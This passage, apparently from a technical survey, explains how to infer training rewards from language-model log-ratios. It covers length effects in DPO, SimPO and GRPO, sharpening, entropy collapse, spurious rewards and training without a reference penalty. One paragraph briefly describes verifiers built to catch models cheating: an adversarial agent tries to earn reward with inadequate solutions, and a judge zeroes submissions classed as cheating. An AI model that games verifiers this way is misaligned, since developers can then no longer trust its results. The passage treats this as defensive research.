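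Length-matched pairs show how much of a preference remains when length is held equal, but not whether the developers rewarded length. To test whether they did, the investigator can measure how the log-ratio changes with length in two sets of responses, one sampled from the policy and one from the reference model. A reward depends on the text, not on which model wrote it, so a reward for length should give similar slopes in both sets. Drift should make the slope more positive for the policy's responses and more negative for the reference model's. The comparison assumes that quality varies with length the same way in both sets.

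An investigator can also look for a reward for length in the marker that ends a response. Suppose the reference ends its response with probability 1% after any token, so that responses average about 100 tokens. A reward for length lowers this probability to 0.5% and doubles the average length. The marker's log-ratio is −0.69, while every other token's is only 0.005. If the investigator removes the marker and rescales the other probabilities to sum to one, their log-ratios become zero. In real text, a reward for length can also favour words that lead to longer passages, so some effect might remain. Liu, Liu and Cohan's Mistral models are consistent with a reward for length, since DPO lowered the end marker's probability more than that of any other common token.

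### Length effects in DPO

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B on two datasets in which preferred responses were slightly longer. In Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected replies 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained models exaggerated the difference, producing answers about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β led to longer answers.

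The researchers then fitted a straight line to the extracted reward as a function of length. Length explained little or none of the variation in reward on responses from the preference data, but 30% to 46% on the policies' own answers. A fixed reward per token should have appeared in both sets, so this result suggests drift. However, the policies' answers were much longer than the training responses. If their lengths also varied more, the same slope would explain a larger share of the variation.

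Within the first 10% of one pass through the dialogue data, the DPO model's answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and its win rate against the preferred replies had peaked. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO learns length quickly and then fails to learn more complex features of quality. If so, an early checkpoint could reveal more about length than about what else the raters valued.

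Searching for likely responses can also increase length. Rafailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several partial responses at each step and extends the most likely ones. Keeping five partial responses raised the win rate of DPO summaries by 10–15%, but keeping more than five made the summaries far longer and lowered their win rate.

To limit length, Park and colleagues subtract α for every token from the reward in the KL-regularised objective and derive a matching DPO loss. The raters' reward is then

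r = β·log(π/π_ref) + α·|y| + a constant for each prompt

where |y| is the number of tokens. The ordinary formula omits α·|y|, so it returns the reward after the length penalty. With α = 0.01, one of the values they used for dialogue, it would place a response 300 tokens longer than another 3 units too low on the raters' scale.

Some length-penalised models matched the average length of ordinary DPO models trained with β = 0.5, but their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries. The rewards extracted from the penalised models still depended on length when the researchers scored the models' own answers.

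*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the DPO loss computes the likelihood of a response, to reduce the influence of length. The resulting models gave answers 10–40% shorter than those from standard DPO. Because the loss no longer uses the ordinary log-ratio, inverting such a model requires the modified likelihood.

### SimPO and average log-probability

Some methods divide by length during training, which changes the correct inversion formula. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace DPO's log-ratio with the average log-probability of a response's tokens:

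reward = (β/|y|)·log π(y|x)

They average log-probabilities over tokens because longer responses usually have lower totals. Training on the total would have to inflate the probabilities of long preferred responses to rank them above short rejected ones. In their experiments, training without dividing by length led to longer but worse responses.

SimPO uses no reference model and no KL penalty, so the formula above is also its inversion formula. Suppose a 100-token response and a 400-token response both have an average log-probability of −0.5 per token after training, so SimPO gives them the same reward. If both averaged −0.6 before training, their log-ratios are 10 and 40, and the ordinary formula would return a large preference for the longer response.

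The loss also includes a target margin γ, typically between 0.5 and 1.5, by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the other's. This widens the gaps between rewards. For a 75% majority, a margin of γ = 1 raises the best-fitting gap from 1.10 to 1.78. Before training has converged, the average log-probability also retains much from the starting model, which SimPO doesn't subtract.

SimPO produced answers of about the same length as DPO but achieved a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rate rose from 26.0% to 40.3% with DPO and to 44.7% with SimPO. The average answer length was 1,837 with DPO and 1,825 with SimPO, both slightly below the original model's 1,899.

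### GRPO and Dr. GRPO

GRPO's original loss divides each response's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this boosts short correct responses more than long ones and penalises long wrong responses less than short ones.

In this example, four responses are equally likely and two are correct. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation gives advantages of 1 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones. The table shows the result of one exact mirror step of size 100 that uses each response's advantage divided by its length.

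| | Short, correct | Long, correct | Long, wrong | Short, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Verifier reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage divided by length | 0.01 | 0.0025 | −0.0025 | −0.01 |
| Log-ratio after the step | 0.75 | 0.00 | −0.50 | −1.25 |

The ordinary formula would suggest that the developers rewarded brevity in correct answers and length in wrong ones. In fact, the verifier ignored length.

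Multiplying each log-ratio by the response's length corrects comparisons only between responses of the same length. The gap between correct and wrong is 2 for the short responses and 0.5 for the long ones, and multiplying by their lengths, 100 and 400, gives 200 in both cases. When the lengths differ, the correction multiplies the constant that ordinarily cancels by a different number for each response, so it no longer cancels. The short correct response would get about 75 and the long correct one about −1, although their rewards were equal.

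A KL penalty can remove the distortion if training converges. When the penalty covers whole responses and the software subtracts it from the rewards before centring them, every response has a net advantage of zero at the optimum, so dividing by length has no effect. This argument doesn't apply exactly to GRPO's original penalty, which acts on each token, and it doesn't apply at all to runs that stop early or have no penalty.

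Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. In their experiments, it prevented wrong responses from growing steadily longer. They also found that several popular open-source implementations of PPO divide by length, although PPO's published objective doesn't.

Removing the bias doesn't necessarily change accuracy much. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct samples with training on only wrong ones, and found the same performance trends with the original GRPO and the unbiased version. An investigator therefore can't tell from benchmark scores which version a developer used.

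### Why per-token log-ratios are not per-token rewards

Since the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, it is tempting to treat each term as the reward for one token. Rafailov and colleagues show that at the exact optimum each term means something else:

β·log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the text so far, a is the next token and s′ is the text with that token added. V(s) is the value of a partial response and measures the reward still to come. It equals β times the logarithm of the average of exp(future reward/β) over the reference model's continuations. The right-hand side is an advantage, which measures how much choosing this token improves the prospects.

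Suppose a solution to a maths problem begins with either "Factor" or "Guess", and the reference model chooses each half the time. Solutions that begin with "Factor" are always correct, and those that begin with "Guess" are always wrong. A verifier gives a reward at the final token, 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and β is 0.5. The value is then 0.717 at the start, 1 after "Factor" and 0 after "Guess".

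| | "Factor" solution | "Guess" solution |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for first token | 0 | 0 |
| β × log-ratio of first token | 0.283 | −0.717 |
| Reward for final token | 1 | 0 |
| β × log-ratio of final token | 0 | 0 |

The correct solution received its whole reward at the final token, but that token's log-ratio is zero because the outcome was already certain. The entire difference in log-ratio between the two solutions comes from the opening word, which received no reward.

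A reward of 1 for writing "Factor" and 0 for every later token would produce the same policy. More generally, adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each token's reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any function Φ that is zero at the end of every response. When these terms are summed over a response, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving a constant that depends only on the prompt. The policy therefore determines the differences in total reward between responses to the same prompt, but not how each total is divided among tokens.

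Per-token log-ratios can still show where a response becomes better or worse. Rafailov and colleagues edited a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, changing the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The DPO model's log-ratios changed mainly at the two errors. The researchers present this as a qualitative example and do not measure how often the method finds errors.

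### How well extracted rewards transfer to new responses

The formula gives a reward for any response, even one unlike anything in the training data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared such rewards with those from explicit reward models, which compute a score with an extra output layer. They trained both kinds on the same preferences, starting from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B.

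On new examples from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate than DPO's extracted reward in 52% of the comparisons, so neither had a clear advantage. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in more than 90% of them. Across five settings with a change of distribution, DPO's extracted reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst. The extracted reward also did worse when the researchers changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the model that wrote the responses.

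The difference affected later training. Lin and colleagues used each reward to label new pairs for two further rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the explicit model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the log-ratio.

Razin and colleagues, whose 2025 experiment with reworded replies exposed a similar weakness, investigated the cause. They prove that a model can raise the log-ratio of good responses without learning to write them, contrary to one proposed explanation, which held that the model must learn to write good responses and that this can be harder than recognising them. To separate correct from wrong responses by a reward margin of δ, a policy needs to raise the total probability of correct responses by at most a factor of exp(δ/β), so that probability may remain tiny.

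They confirmed this with a puzzle in which the model must find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The log-ratio identified correct routes in unseen networks with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for an explicit model, but the policy never generated a correct route.

Their own explanation is that log-ratios depend too heavily on the exact tokens in a response. An explicit reward model computes its score from a vector that represents the whole response. If training adjusts only the output layer, a step on one preference pair raises the score of any new response whose vector is more similar to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. Responses with the same meaning often have similar vectors even when their wording differs, so a step that raises the score of one tends to raise the score of the other.

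For a log-ratio, the same step adds a term for each pair of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. When the training response was the preferred one and the two tokens appear in similar contexts, the term raises the new response's reward if the tokens match. If the tokens differ but could plausibly replace each other, the term can lower the reward, so a paraphrase of a preferred response may lose reward.

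Razin and colleagues prove an extreme case for one-token responses when training changes only the output layer. The loss on a pair depends only on the logits of its two tokens, because the normalizing term they share cancels. Training therefore leaves the output vectors of tokens absent from the data unchanged, and the log-ratio ranks pairs of such tokens no better than chance, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if its internal vectors capture the relevant difference.

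The larger experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on general chat preferences or on maths. A wording shift keeps the subject but changes how the responses express it, for example by paraphrase or translation. A subject shift moves to a different domain.

| Training data | Test | Explicit reward model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
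| General chat | Wording shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Subject shift | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Wording shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Subject shift | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The log-ratio did better than the explicit model when training moved from chat to maths and code. Lin and colleagues didn't test code or reasoning, so the two papers don't directly conflict, but a change of distribution evidently doesn't always favour explicit models. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. For inversion, a ranking of responses is more credible if it stays the same when the responses are reworded, which can be checked with only a few paraphrases of each.

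### Endogenous rewards from a single model

Some researchers calculate a reward from a single model's logits, without a reference model, and call it an endogenous reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the claim that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, treat the logits as estimates of total future reward and subtract the value of the text that follows each token. With a temperature of 1 and no discount on later rewards, the result for a token is

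log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

where V(s) is now the logarithm of the sum of exp(logit) over all possible next tokens. They argue that next-token prediction is equivalent to offline inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from recorded behaviour. Like the argument that SFT learns a reward, this assumes that the writers were already choosing well, so the reward explains what people wrote, whether or not it was correct or useful.

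Summing the token rewards cancels the intermediate values. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the total as log π(y|x) plus a constant for the prompt. This is the same score that an investigator gets by leaving out the reference model, so it has the same loss of accuracy on preference benchmarks. The individual token rewards are also arbitrary, because adding a constant to every logit at one position changes the value V there without changing any probability.

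Gu and colleagues then divide the total by length to reduce length bias, a step that doesn't follow from the derivation. They also point out that likelihood is an unreliable measure of quality. A model may give "pros and cons" a higher probability than "cons and pros" because it is more common, even though the two phrases mean the same thing. To correct for this, they combine the score with the model's choices when the responses are presented as options in a multiple-choice question.

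Training on an endogenous reward can magnify such habits. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) use the log-probabilities of a model fine-tuned on good writing as the reward for further training. Without a penalty, this training favours the most likely token at every position, and the text becomes predictable and repetitive. They call this effect triviality bias. Chen and colleagues describe a related "mimetic bias" in reasoning, where the reward favours steps that resemble the training text over steps that are logically valid.

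Wang and colleagues add a second term to the reward, the log-ratio between the fine-tuned model and the model it started from. They give this term less weight when the fine-tuned model assigns a token a very high probability. The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on writing and Qwen2.5-7B-Math on maths.

| | After SFT | Endogenous reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing | 83.1 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
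| Literature and arts | 63.1 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| Maths, average of six benchmarks | 44.1 | 48.9 | 50.2 |

The uncorrected reward also improved on SFT in all three cases, so a model's confidence contains some information about quality. But these scores measure the output of the newly trained models. They don't test whether either reward matches one a developer used to train the original model.

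## Sharpening and loss of variety that look like a reward

Rewarding a model for the likelihood of its own responses makes responses that were already likely even more likely. This effect, called sharpening, adds no information about which responses are better. It can also happen by accident, when developers reward something else or assign rewards at random. The inversion formula still returns a reward, but that reward only reflects how likely each response already was under the starting model.

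### Raising the starting model to a power

Suppose training only turns the starting model π_0 into a power of itself, with α greater than 1:

π(y) = π_0(y)^α / Σ_y′ π_0(y′)^α

Taking logarithms gives the extracted reward:

β·log(π/π_0) = β·(α − 1)·log π_0 − a constant for each prompt

In the example with answers A, B and C, α = 2 squares each probability and rescales the results.

| | A | B | C |
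|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Squared | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Policy | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 |
| Extracted reward with β = 0.5 | 0.133 | −0.214 | −0.763 |

The formula scores A 0.35 above B and B 0.55 above C, although nothing rewarded A. If B and C are the correct answers, the chance of a correct answer has fallen from 40% to 22%.

Developers could also have produced this policy on purpose. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) shows that π_0^α is the exact KL-regularised optimum for the reward β·(α − 1)·log π_0. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) proposed such training, with the model's log-likelihood as a "self-reward" and a KL penalty towards the base model. The two models' probabilities can't show whether the developers chose that reward or the sharpening was a side effect.

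Sharpening can also look like a reward for brevity, because log π_0 is a sum over tokens. If the starting model's log-probability averages −0.5 per token, a 400-token response has a total 150 lower than a 100-token response. Even with α = 1.1 and β = 0.1, the longer response's extracted reward is 1.5 lower. When Talwar and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B towards α = 4, the model's answers became so short that the researchers could not report a score.

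Lowering the sampling temperature sharpens a model without any training. A temperature of 0.5 squares each next-token probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. An investigator who estimated a hosted model's probabilities from such samples would find a similar false reward. The rescaling adds −log Σ_v p(v)^α to that reward for each token, where v runs over the vocabulary and α is 1 divided by the temperature. This term is never negative, so it offsets some or all of the apparent penalty on length.

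### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ_y π(y)·log π(y)

Researchers usually measure a language model's entropy by averaging the entropy of its next-token distribution over many positions. Entropy collapse is a large fall in this average during training, to near zero.

Reward training doesn't have to reduce entropy. In the example, the starting model's entropy is 0.90 nats. Squaring the probabilities lowers it to 0.59, but the optimum for rewards of 0, 1 and 1 at β = 0.5 has an entropy of 0.92, because the rewarded answers were the rarer ones. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the general rule. For a small step,

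change in entropy ≈ −(covariance of log π and the change in the logits)

Raising answers that are already likely lowers entropy, and raising rare ones increases it. In their experiments, the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

Several features of practical training push a model towards common answers. The ordinary policy gradient scales each answer's update by its probability, and a finite group of samples can miss rare answers. If one correct answer has a probability of 30% and another 1%, a group of eight samples contains the common one 94% of the time and the rare one 8%. When a group misses an answer, the update leaves its logit unchanged, as if it had received the average reward. Over many visits to a prompt, the rare answer would get its share of updates, but a run that visits each prompt only a few times may never sample it.

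Clipping also treats common and rare tokens differently. With ε = 0.2, it never cuts off upward pushes on a token whose probability is above 0.83, because the upper limit of 1.2 times that probability exceeds 1. It does stop downward pushes on such a token once its probability has fallen by a fifth. For a token with a probability of 0.01, clipping stops upward pushes at 0.012.

Cui and colleagues measured the effect in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on maths and code. They set the KL coefficient to zero, so the runs had no finite optimum. Averaged over the models, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Within each run, this curve fitted accuracy R closely:

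R = −a·exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. The curve has a ceiling of b − a, reached when entropy is zero, and Cui and colleagues concluded that models trade entropy for performance. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links more severe entropy collapse to worse calibration, meaning the model's confidence matches its accuracy less well.

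Later tests support the correlation better than they support entropy as a cause. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in three runs, two of them with an entropy bonus for the first 500 steps, and then continued all three for 500 steps without one. The bonuses raised entropy but not final accuracy. Jia and colleagues also warn that averaging a dozen runs can make the correlation look more regular than it is in individual runs.

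Remedies aimed at entropy have had mixed results as well. Cui and colleagues used Clip-Cov and KL-Cov to restrain the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* gives their average improvement over GRPO as 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Jia and colleagues tested versions of both methods built on DAPO, a GRPO variant, against DAPO itself. On Qwen3-8B, DAPO averaged 61.9%, KL-Cov 61.1% and Clip-Cov 58.0%. On Llama 3.2 3B, DAPO averaged 24.0%, KL-Cov 25.1% and Clip-Cov 23.3%. Jia and colleagues' own method, which divides a fixed reward among the correct responses in each group, usually improved accuracy while entropy fell, so low entropy alone doesn't show that a model has merely sharpened.

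### Random, majority-vote and confidence rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual check for correct answers with weaker or meaningless ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | What earned it | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The known answer | 29.1 |
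| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

A majority-vote reward is a real reward, and the formula would recover it at the optimum. In the example, A is the majority answer, so it would earn 1 and the others 0, and the formula would correctly put A ahead by 1. That lead would not be evidence that A is right, or that the developers had checked whether it was. With coin-toss rewards, every response has the same expected reward, so any difference in extracted reward between responses is an artefact of training.

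Shao and colleagues traced part of the improvement to the model's habit of writing Python code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, although it could not run any. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Simply starting each answer with a sentence that promised to use Python raised accuracy by 15.0 points. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If these shares were probabilities for one prompt, the log-odds of using code would have risen by 2.5, and the formula would return a reward of 2.5β for writing Python.

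Talwar and colleagues rewarded confidence directly, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards α = 4 with no information about correctness. Its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 78.4% on MATH-500 and from 35.9% to 41.0% on GPQA. Sampling the original model at a temperature of 0.25 gave 75.4% and 35.1%.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own samples from an approximate power distribution with α = 4. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 50.8% to 64.3% with ordinary sampling. They also explain when sharpening helps:

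rate of change of expected reward with α = covariance of the reward and log π_0 under the current policy

Sharpening raises accuracy if correct answers tend to be more likely than incorrect ones. In the example, the covariance at the start is −0.23, so sharpening lowers accuracy. A model with random weights also became more confident under power sampling, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

### Contamination and dependence on the model family

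Shao and colleagues found that most of the spurious gains did not carry over to Llama 3 and Olmo 2 models, which usually improved little or got worse unless the reward was informative. Olmo 2 7B SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were right, compared with 40% of the rest, so amplifying the same habit of writing code would hurt this model.

Part of the gain may also come from test problems in the pretraining data. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Likewise, the weaker rewards changed the score of Shao and colleagues' model by −0.4 to 4.5 points on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition held after the models' training data ended.

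Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the baselines, arguing that a model improved by reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in the prompt, since prompting requires no training. Shao and colleagues themselves found that even irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score substantially.

Contamination doesn't explain everything, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. It used two Olmo 2 7B checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after 5 billion more tokens of selected data. Both learned from the same stored responses and coin tosses, in 16 runs for each combination.

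| Source of the responses | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

One run raised the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80.0%, far above the average, so the outcome depends heavily on chance. The two models changed by different amounts even though the rewards were identical within each row. A log-ratio can therefore reflect what a model was ready to learn as much as what the training rewarded.

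Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, which can amplify existing habits even when the reward is uninformative. In the 2025 experiments, runs without clipping did not improve steadily, though some improved or declined by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. *Checking the Checkers* describes an opposing view, that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that stronger models benefit more. It considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

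### New abilities or only sharpening

The wider dispute is whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct.

Several small recent studies have found evidence of sharpening. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B before and after 200 steps of training. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@4 to pass@16 by about 4.8, but with 64 attempts the base model solved more problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, always choosing the most likely token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. Even before training, the model solved all 29 within 64 random samples. Longer training did modestly improve its reasoning.

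*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finishes eight attempts at a problem and gets all of them wrong. Such gains were rare. If anything, this test overstates how much new knowledge reinforcement learning adds, because a base model with a 5% chance of success per attempt fails all eight 66% of the time.

By contrast, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. It attributes sharpening to earlier SFT on solutions to the same questions, which leaves less to discover.

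Researchers also disagree about whether sampling can replace training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) drew approximate samples from the base model's power distribution and, on single attempts, matched a model trained with reinforcement learning. Talwar and colleagues later found that such samplers don't reach the power distribution in realistic time, and that picking the most likely of several samples recovers most of the benefit. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) studied hard competition problems and credits reinforcement learning with "a few decisions the base model would not make".

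The results conflict less than they seem to, because pass@k depends on the starting point and the length of training. Most of these experiments also used small models and short runs, so they provide little evidence about what much longer training can add to the largest models.

A rise in pass@k doesn't rule out sharpening either. Talwar and colleagues found that α = 1.5 raised pass@k at large k, although α = 4 lowered it. Suppose a model gives one correct response a probability of 1% and spreads the rest evenly over 990 wrong ones. Raising the probabilities to the power 1.5 and renormalizing increases the correct response's probability to 3.1%, which increases pass@64 from 47% to 87%.

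A fall in pass@k is more informative about inversion. At the KL-regularised optimum for a verifier reward, the policy is more likely than the base model to be correct on every prompt the base model can answer either correctly or incorrectly, so its pass@k must be higher for every k. If the base model really does solve more problems in 64 attempts, the trained policy isn't at that optimum, and its log-ratios contain something besides the verifier reward.

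### Testing for sharpening with a regression

An investigator who suspects sharpening can test how well the starting model's log-probability predicts the extracted reward. The test needs a verifier for the task, such as a check of final answers, and many responses to each prompt. The investigator scores every response with both models and fits

log(π/π_0) = a·log π_0 + b·v + c·length + a constant for each prompt

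where v is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Under pure sharpening, a is α − 1 and b is zero. At the exact optimum for the verifier reward, a is zero and b is 1/β. The length term matters because longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities. Fitting the model again without log π_0, and then without v, shows how much each adds, preferably on prompts left out of the fit.

Both variables can fit the log-ratios well even when only one is responsible for them. In the example, the verifier reward produces the log-ratios, yet log π_0 alone explains 63% of their variation. Its slope is negative, however, which would mean flattening instead of sharpening. With only three responses to one prompt, the full equation would fit any set of log-ratios.

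Unfinished training on a real reward can also make the recovered reward correlate with prior likelihood. Fitting correct and wrong responses separately helps distinguish this from sharpening.

| | Pure sharpening | Exact optimum for the verifier reward | Short run of the ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope on log π_0, correct responses | Positive | Zero | Positive |
| Slope on log π_0, wrong responses | Positive | Zero | Negative |
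| Correct minus wrong, at equal likelihood | Zero | 1/β | Positive |

The last column assumes that each response has its own adjustable number. In a real network, responses share weights, which will blur these patterns, so the investigator should run the same regression on models whose training is known, including one trained on random rewards.

Errors in log π_0 bias the slope downward, because log π_0 appears on both sides of the equation. If the two models are identical but errors make up 10% of the variance in the measured log π_0, a regression on log π_0 alone gives a slope of −0.1 instead of zero. A substitute reference can therefore hide mild sharpening.

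Even if the inferred reward fits log π_0 perfectly, the developers may have intended it, because a real reward may correlate with prior likelihood. Good models often assign higher probability to correct answers than to wrong ones, which is why sharpening improved Qwen's maths scores. Some developers also reward likelihood deliberately. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) rewarded reasoning by the log-probability that the model gave the reference answer after that reasoning. On problems with checkable answers, this worked at least as well as a reward of 0 or 1 for correctness.

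When likelihood and correctness rise together, the regression can't separate their effects. The most informative prompts are those where the starting model's most common answer is wrong. In the example, sharpening makes B and C less likely overall, while the verifier reward makes them more likely. The model must sometimes sample the correct answer to such a prompt, because otherwise even a verifier reward may barely change that answer's probability.

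## Reasoning models trained without a reference penalty

Many developers train reasoning models on verifier rewards with no KL penalty, as Cui and colleagues did in their experiments on entropy collapse. Without that penalty, there is no KL-regularised optimum. Anyone with the models from before and after training can still calculate the log-ratios of their probabilities, but much of what those ratios contain didn't come from the verifier.

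### Recipes that set β to zero

Three well-known recipes from 2025 dropped the penalty. DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that a model learning to write long reasoning may have to move far from its starting point, so the penalty is unnecessary. Magistral, from Mistral AI, gives a similar reason and adds that the penalty didn't justify the compute needed to run a second model. Open-Reasoner-Zero found that plain PPO without a penalty was enough to keep accuracy and response length rising. Ai2 also left the penalty out when training Olmo 3 Think.

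Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, also argue that checking the final answer removes one of the main reasons for the penalty, because the check works on any text. A reward model learned from human comparisons is reliable only on text like its training data, so a policy trained with one has to stay close to that text.

That argument requires a verifier that the policy can't fool. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how much work building one can take. For terminal tasks, the company had an adversarial agent try to earn full reward with inadequate solutions, and discarded every task where it succeeded. For software engineering, a model-based judge examined the submissions that passed the tests and gave zero reward to those it classed as cheating.

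Some runs belong in this group even though their configuration lists a penalty. A K1 penalty in the loss has no effect on average. With a β as small as DeepSeek-R1's 0.001, when training stops probably matters far more than the penalty.

### Why there is no inverse

With β = 0, training maximises expected reward alone. In the example with answers A, B and C and rewards of 0, 1 and 1, every policy that never answers A gets the maximum expected reward of 1. Such a policy can split its answers between B and C evenly or three to one, or always answer C.

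Inferring the reward from the policy is no easier. Suppose an investigator treats A's probability as zero and assumes that training has converged. A's reward could be 0, 0.99 or −1,000, as long as B and C tie for the highest reward. If the policy always answers C, B's reward could also be anything up to 1.

Setting β to 0 in the inversion formula gives every answer a reward of zero. Strictly speaking, this is correct. A language model gives every answer a nonzero probability, so it can maximise expected reward only if all answers to the same prompt earn the same reward.

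A very small β would restore a unique optimum. As β shrinks towards zero, the KL-regularised optimum for the example approaches probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 0.25, which keep B and C in the reference's ratio of 3 to 1. But training with β = 0 doesn't have to end there, because many policies are optimal and the optimiser determines which one training approaches.

### The same reward under two optimisers

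Exact mirror ascent approaches that limit. After k steps of size η, A's log-ratio is kη lower than B's and C's. B and C have the same log-ratio, which levels off at log(1/0.4), or about 0.92, because their total probability started at 0.4 and can't exceed 1. A's log-ratio falls without bound.

Under the ordinary policy gradient, B pulls ahead of C because B started out more likely. The table compares the two methods at points where A has the same probability under both, assuming exact gradients, very small steps and a separate logit for each answer.

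| A's probability | Method | B to C | Log-ratio of A | Log-ratio of B | Log-ratio of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Mirror ascent | 3 to 1 | −1.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 10% | Policy gradient | 8 to 1 | −1.79 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 1% | Mirror ascent | 3 to 1 | −4.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1% | Policy gradient | 24 to 1 | −4.09 | 1.15 | −0.93 |
| 0.1% | Mirror ascent | 3 to 1 | −6.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.1% | Policy gradient | 74 to 1 | −6.40 | 1.19 | −2.02 |

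Under the policy gradient, C eventually becomes less likely than it was before training, although it is correct and always earns full reward. Its logit rises at each step, but B's rises so much faster that C's share of the probability shrinks. If training continued forever, B's probability would approach 1. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes how fast the probabilities move in this example but not the path they follow, provided the groups are large.

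A's apparent penalty therefore measures how long training ran, and the apparent preference for B over C comes from the starting model and the optimiser. In a real run, chance also matters, because an answer that happens to appear more often in early samples gets more of the early updates. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* lists such "rich-get-richer dynamics" among the ways the starting model shapes reinforcement learning.

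A single run can also train longer on some subjects than on others. Reflection AI trained Beam only on mathematics, science and competitive programming from 26% to 52% of its run, and only on software engineering from 52% to 65%. Without a reference penalty, a schedule like this would produce larger log-ratio gaps in the subjects that got more updates, even if every correct answer earned the same reward.

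### What the log-ratios still show

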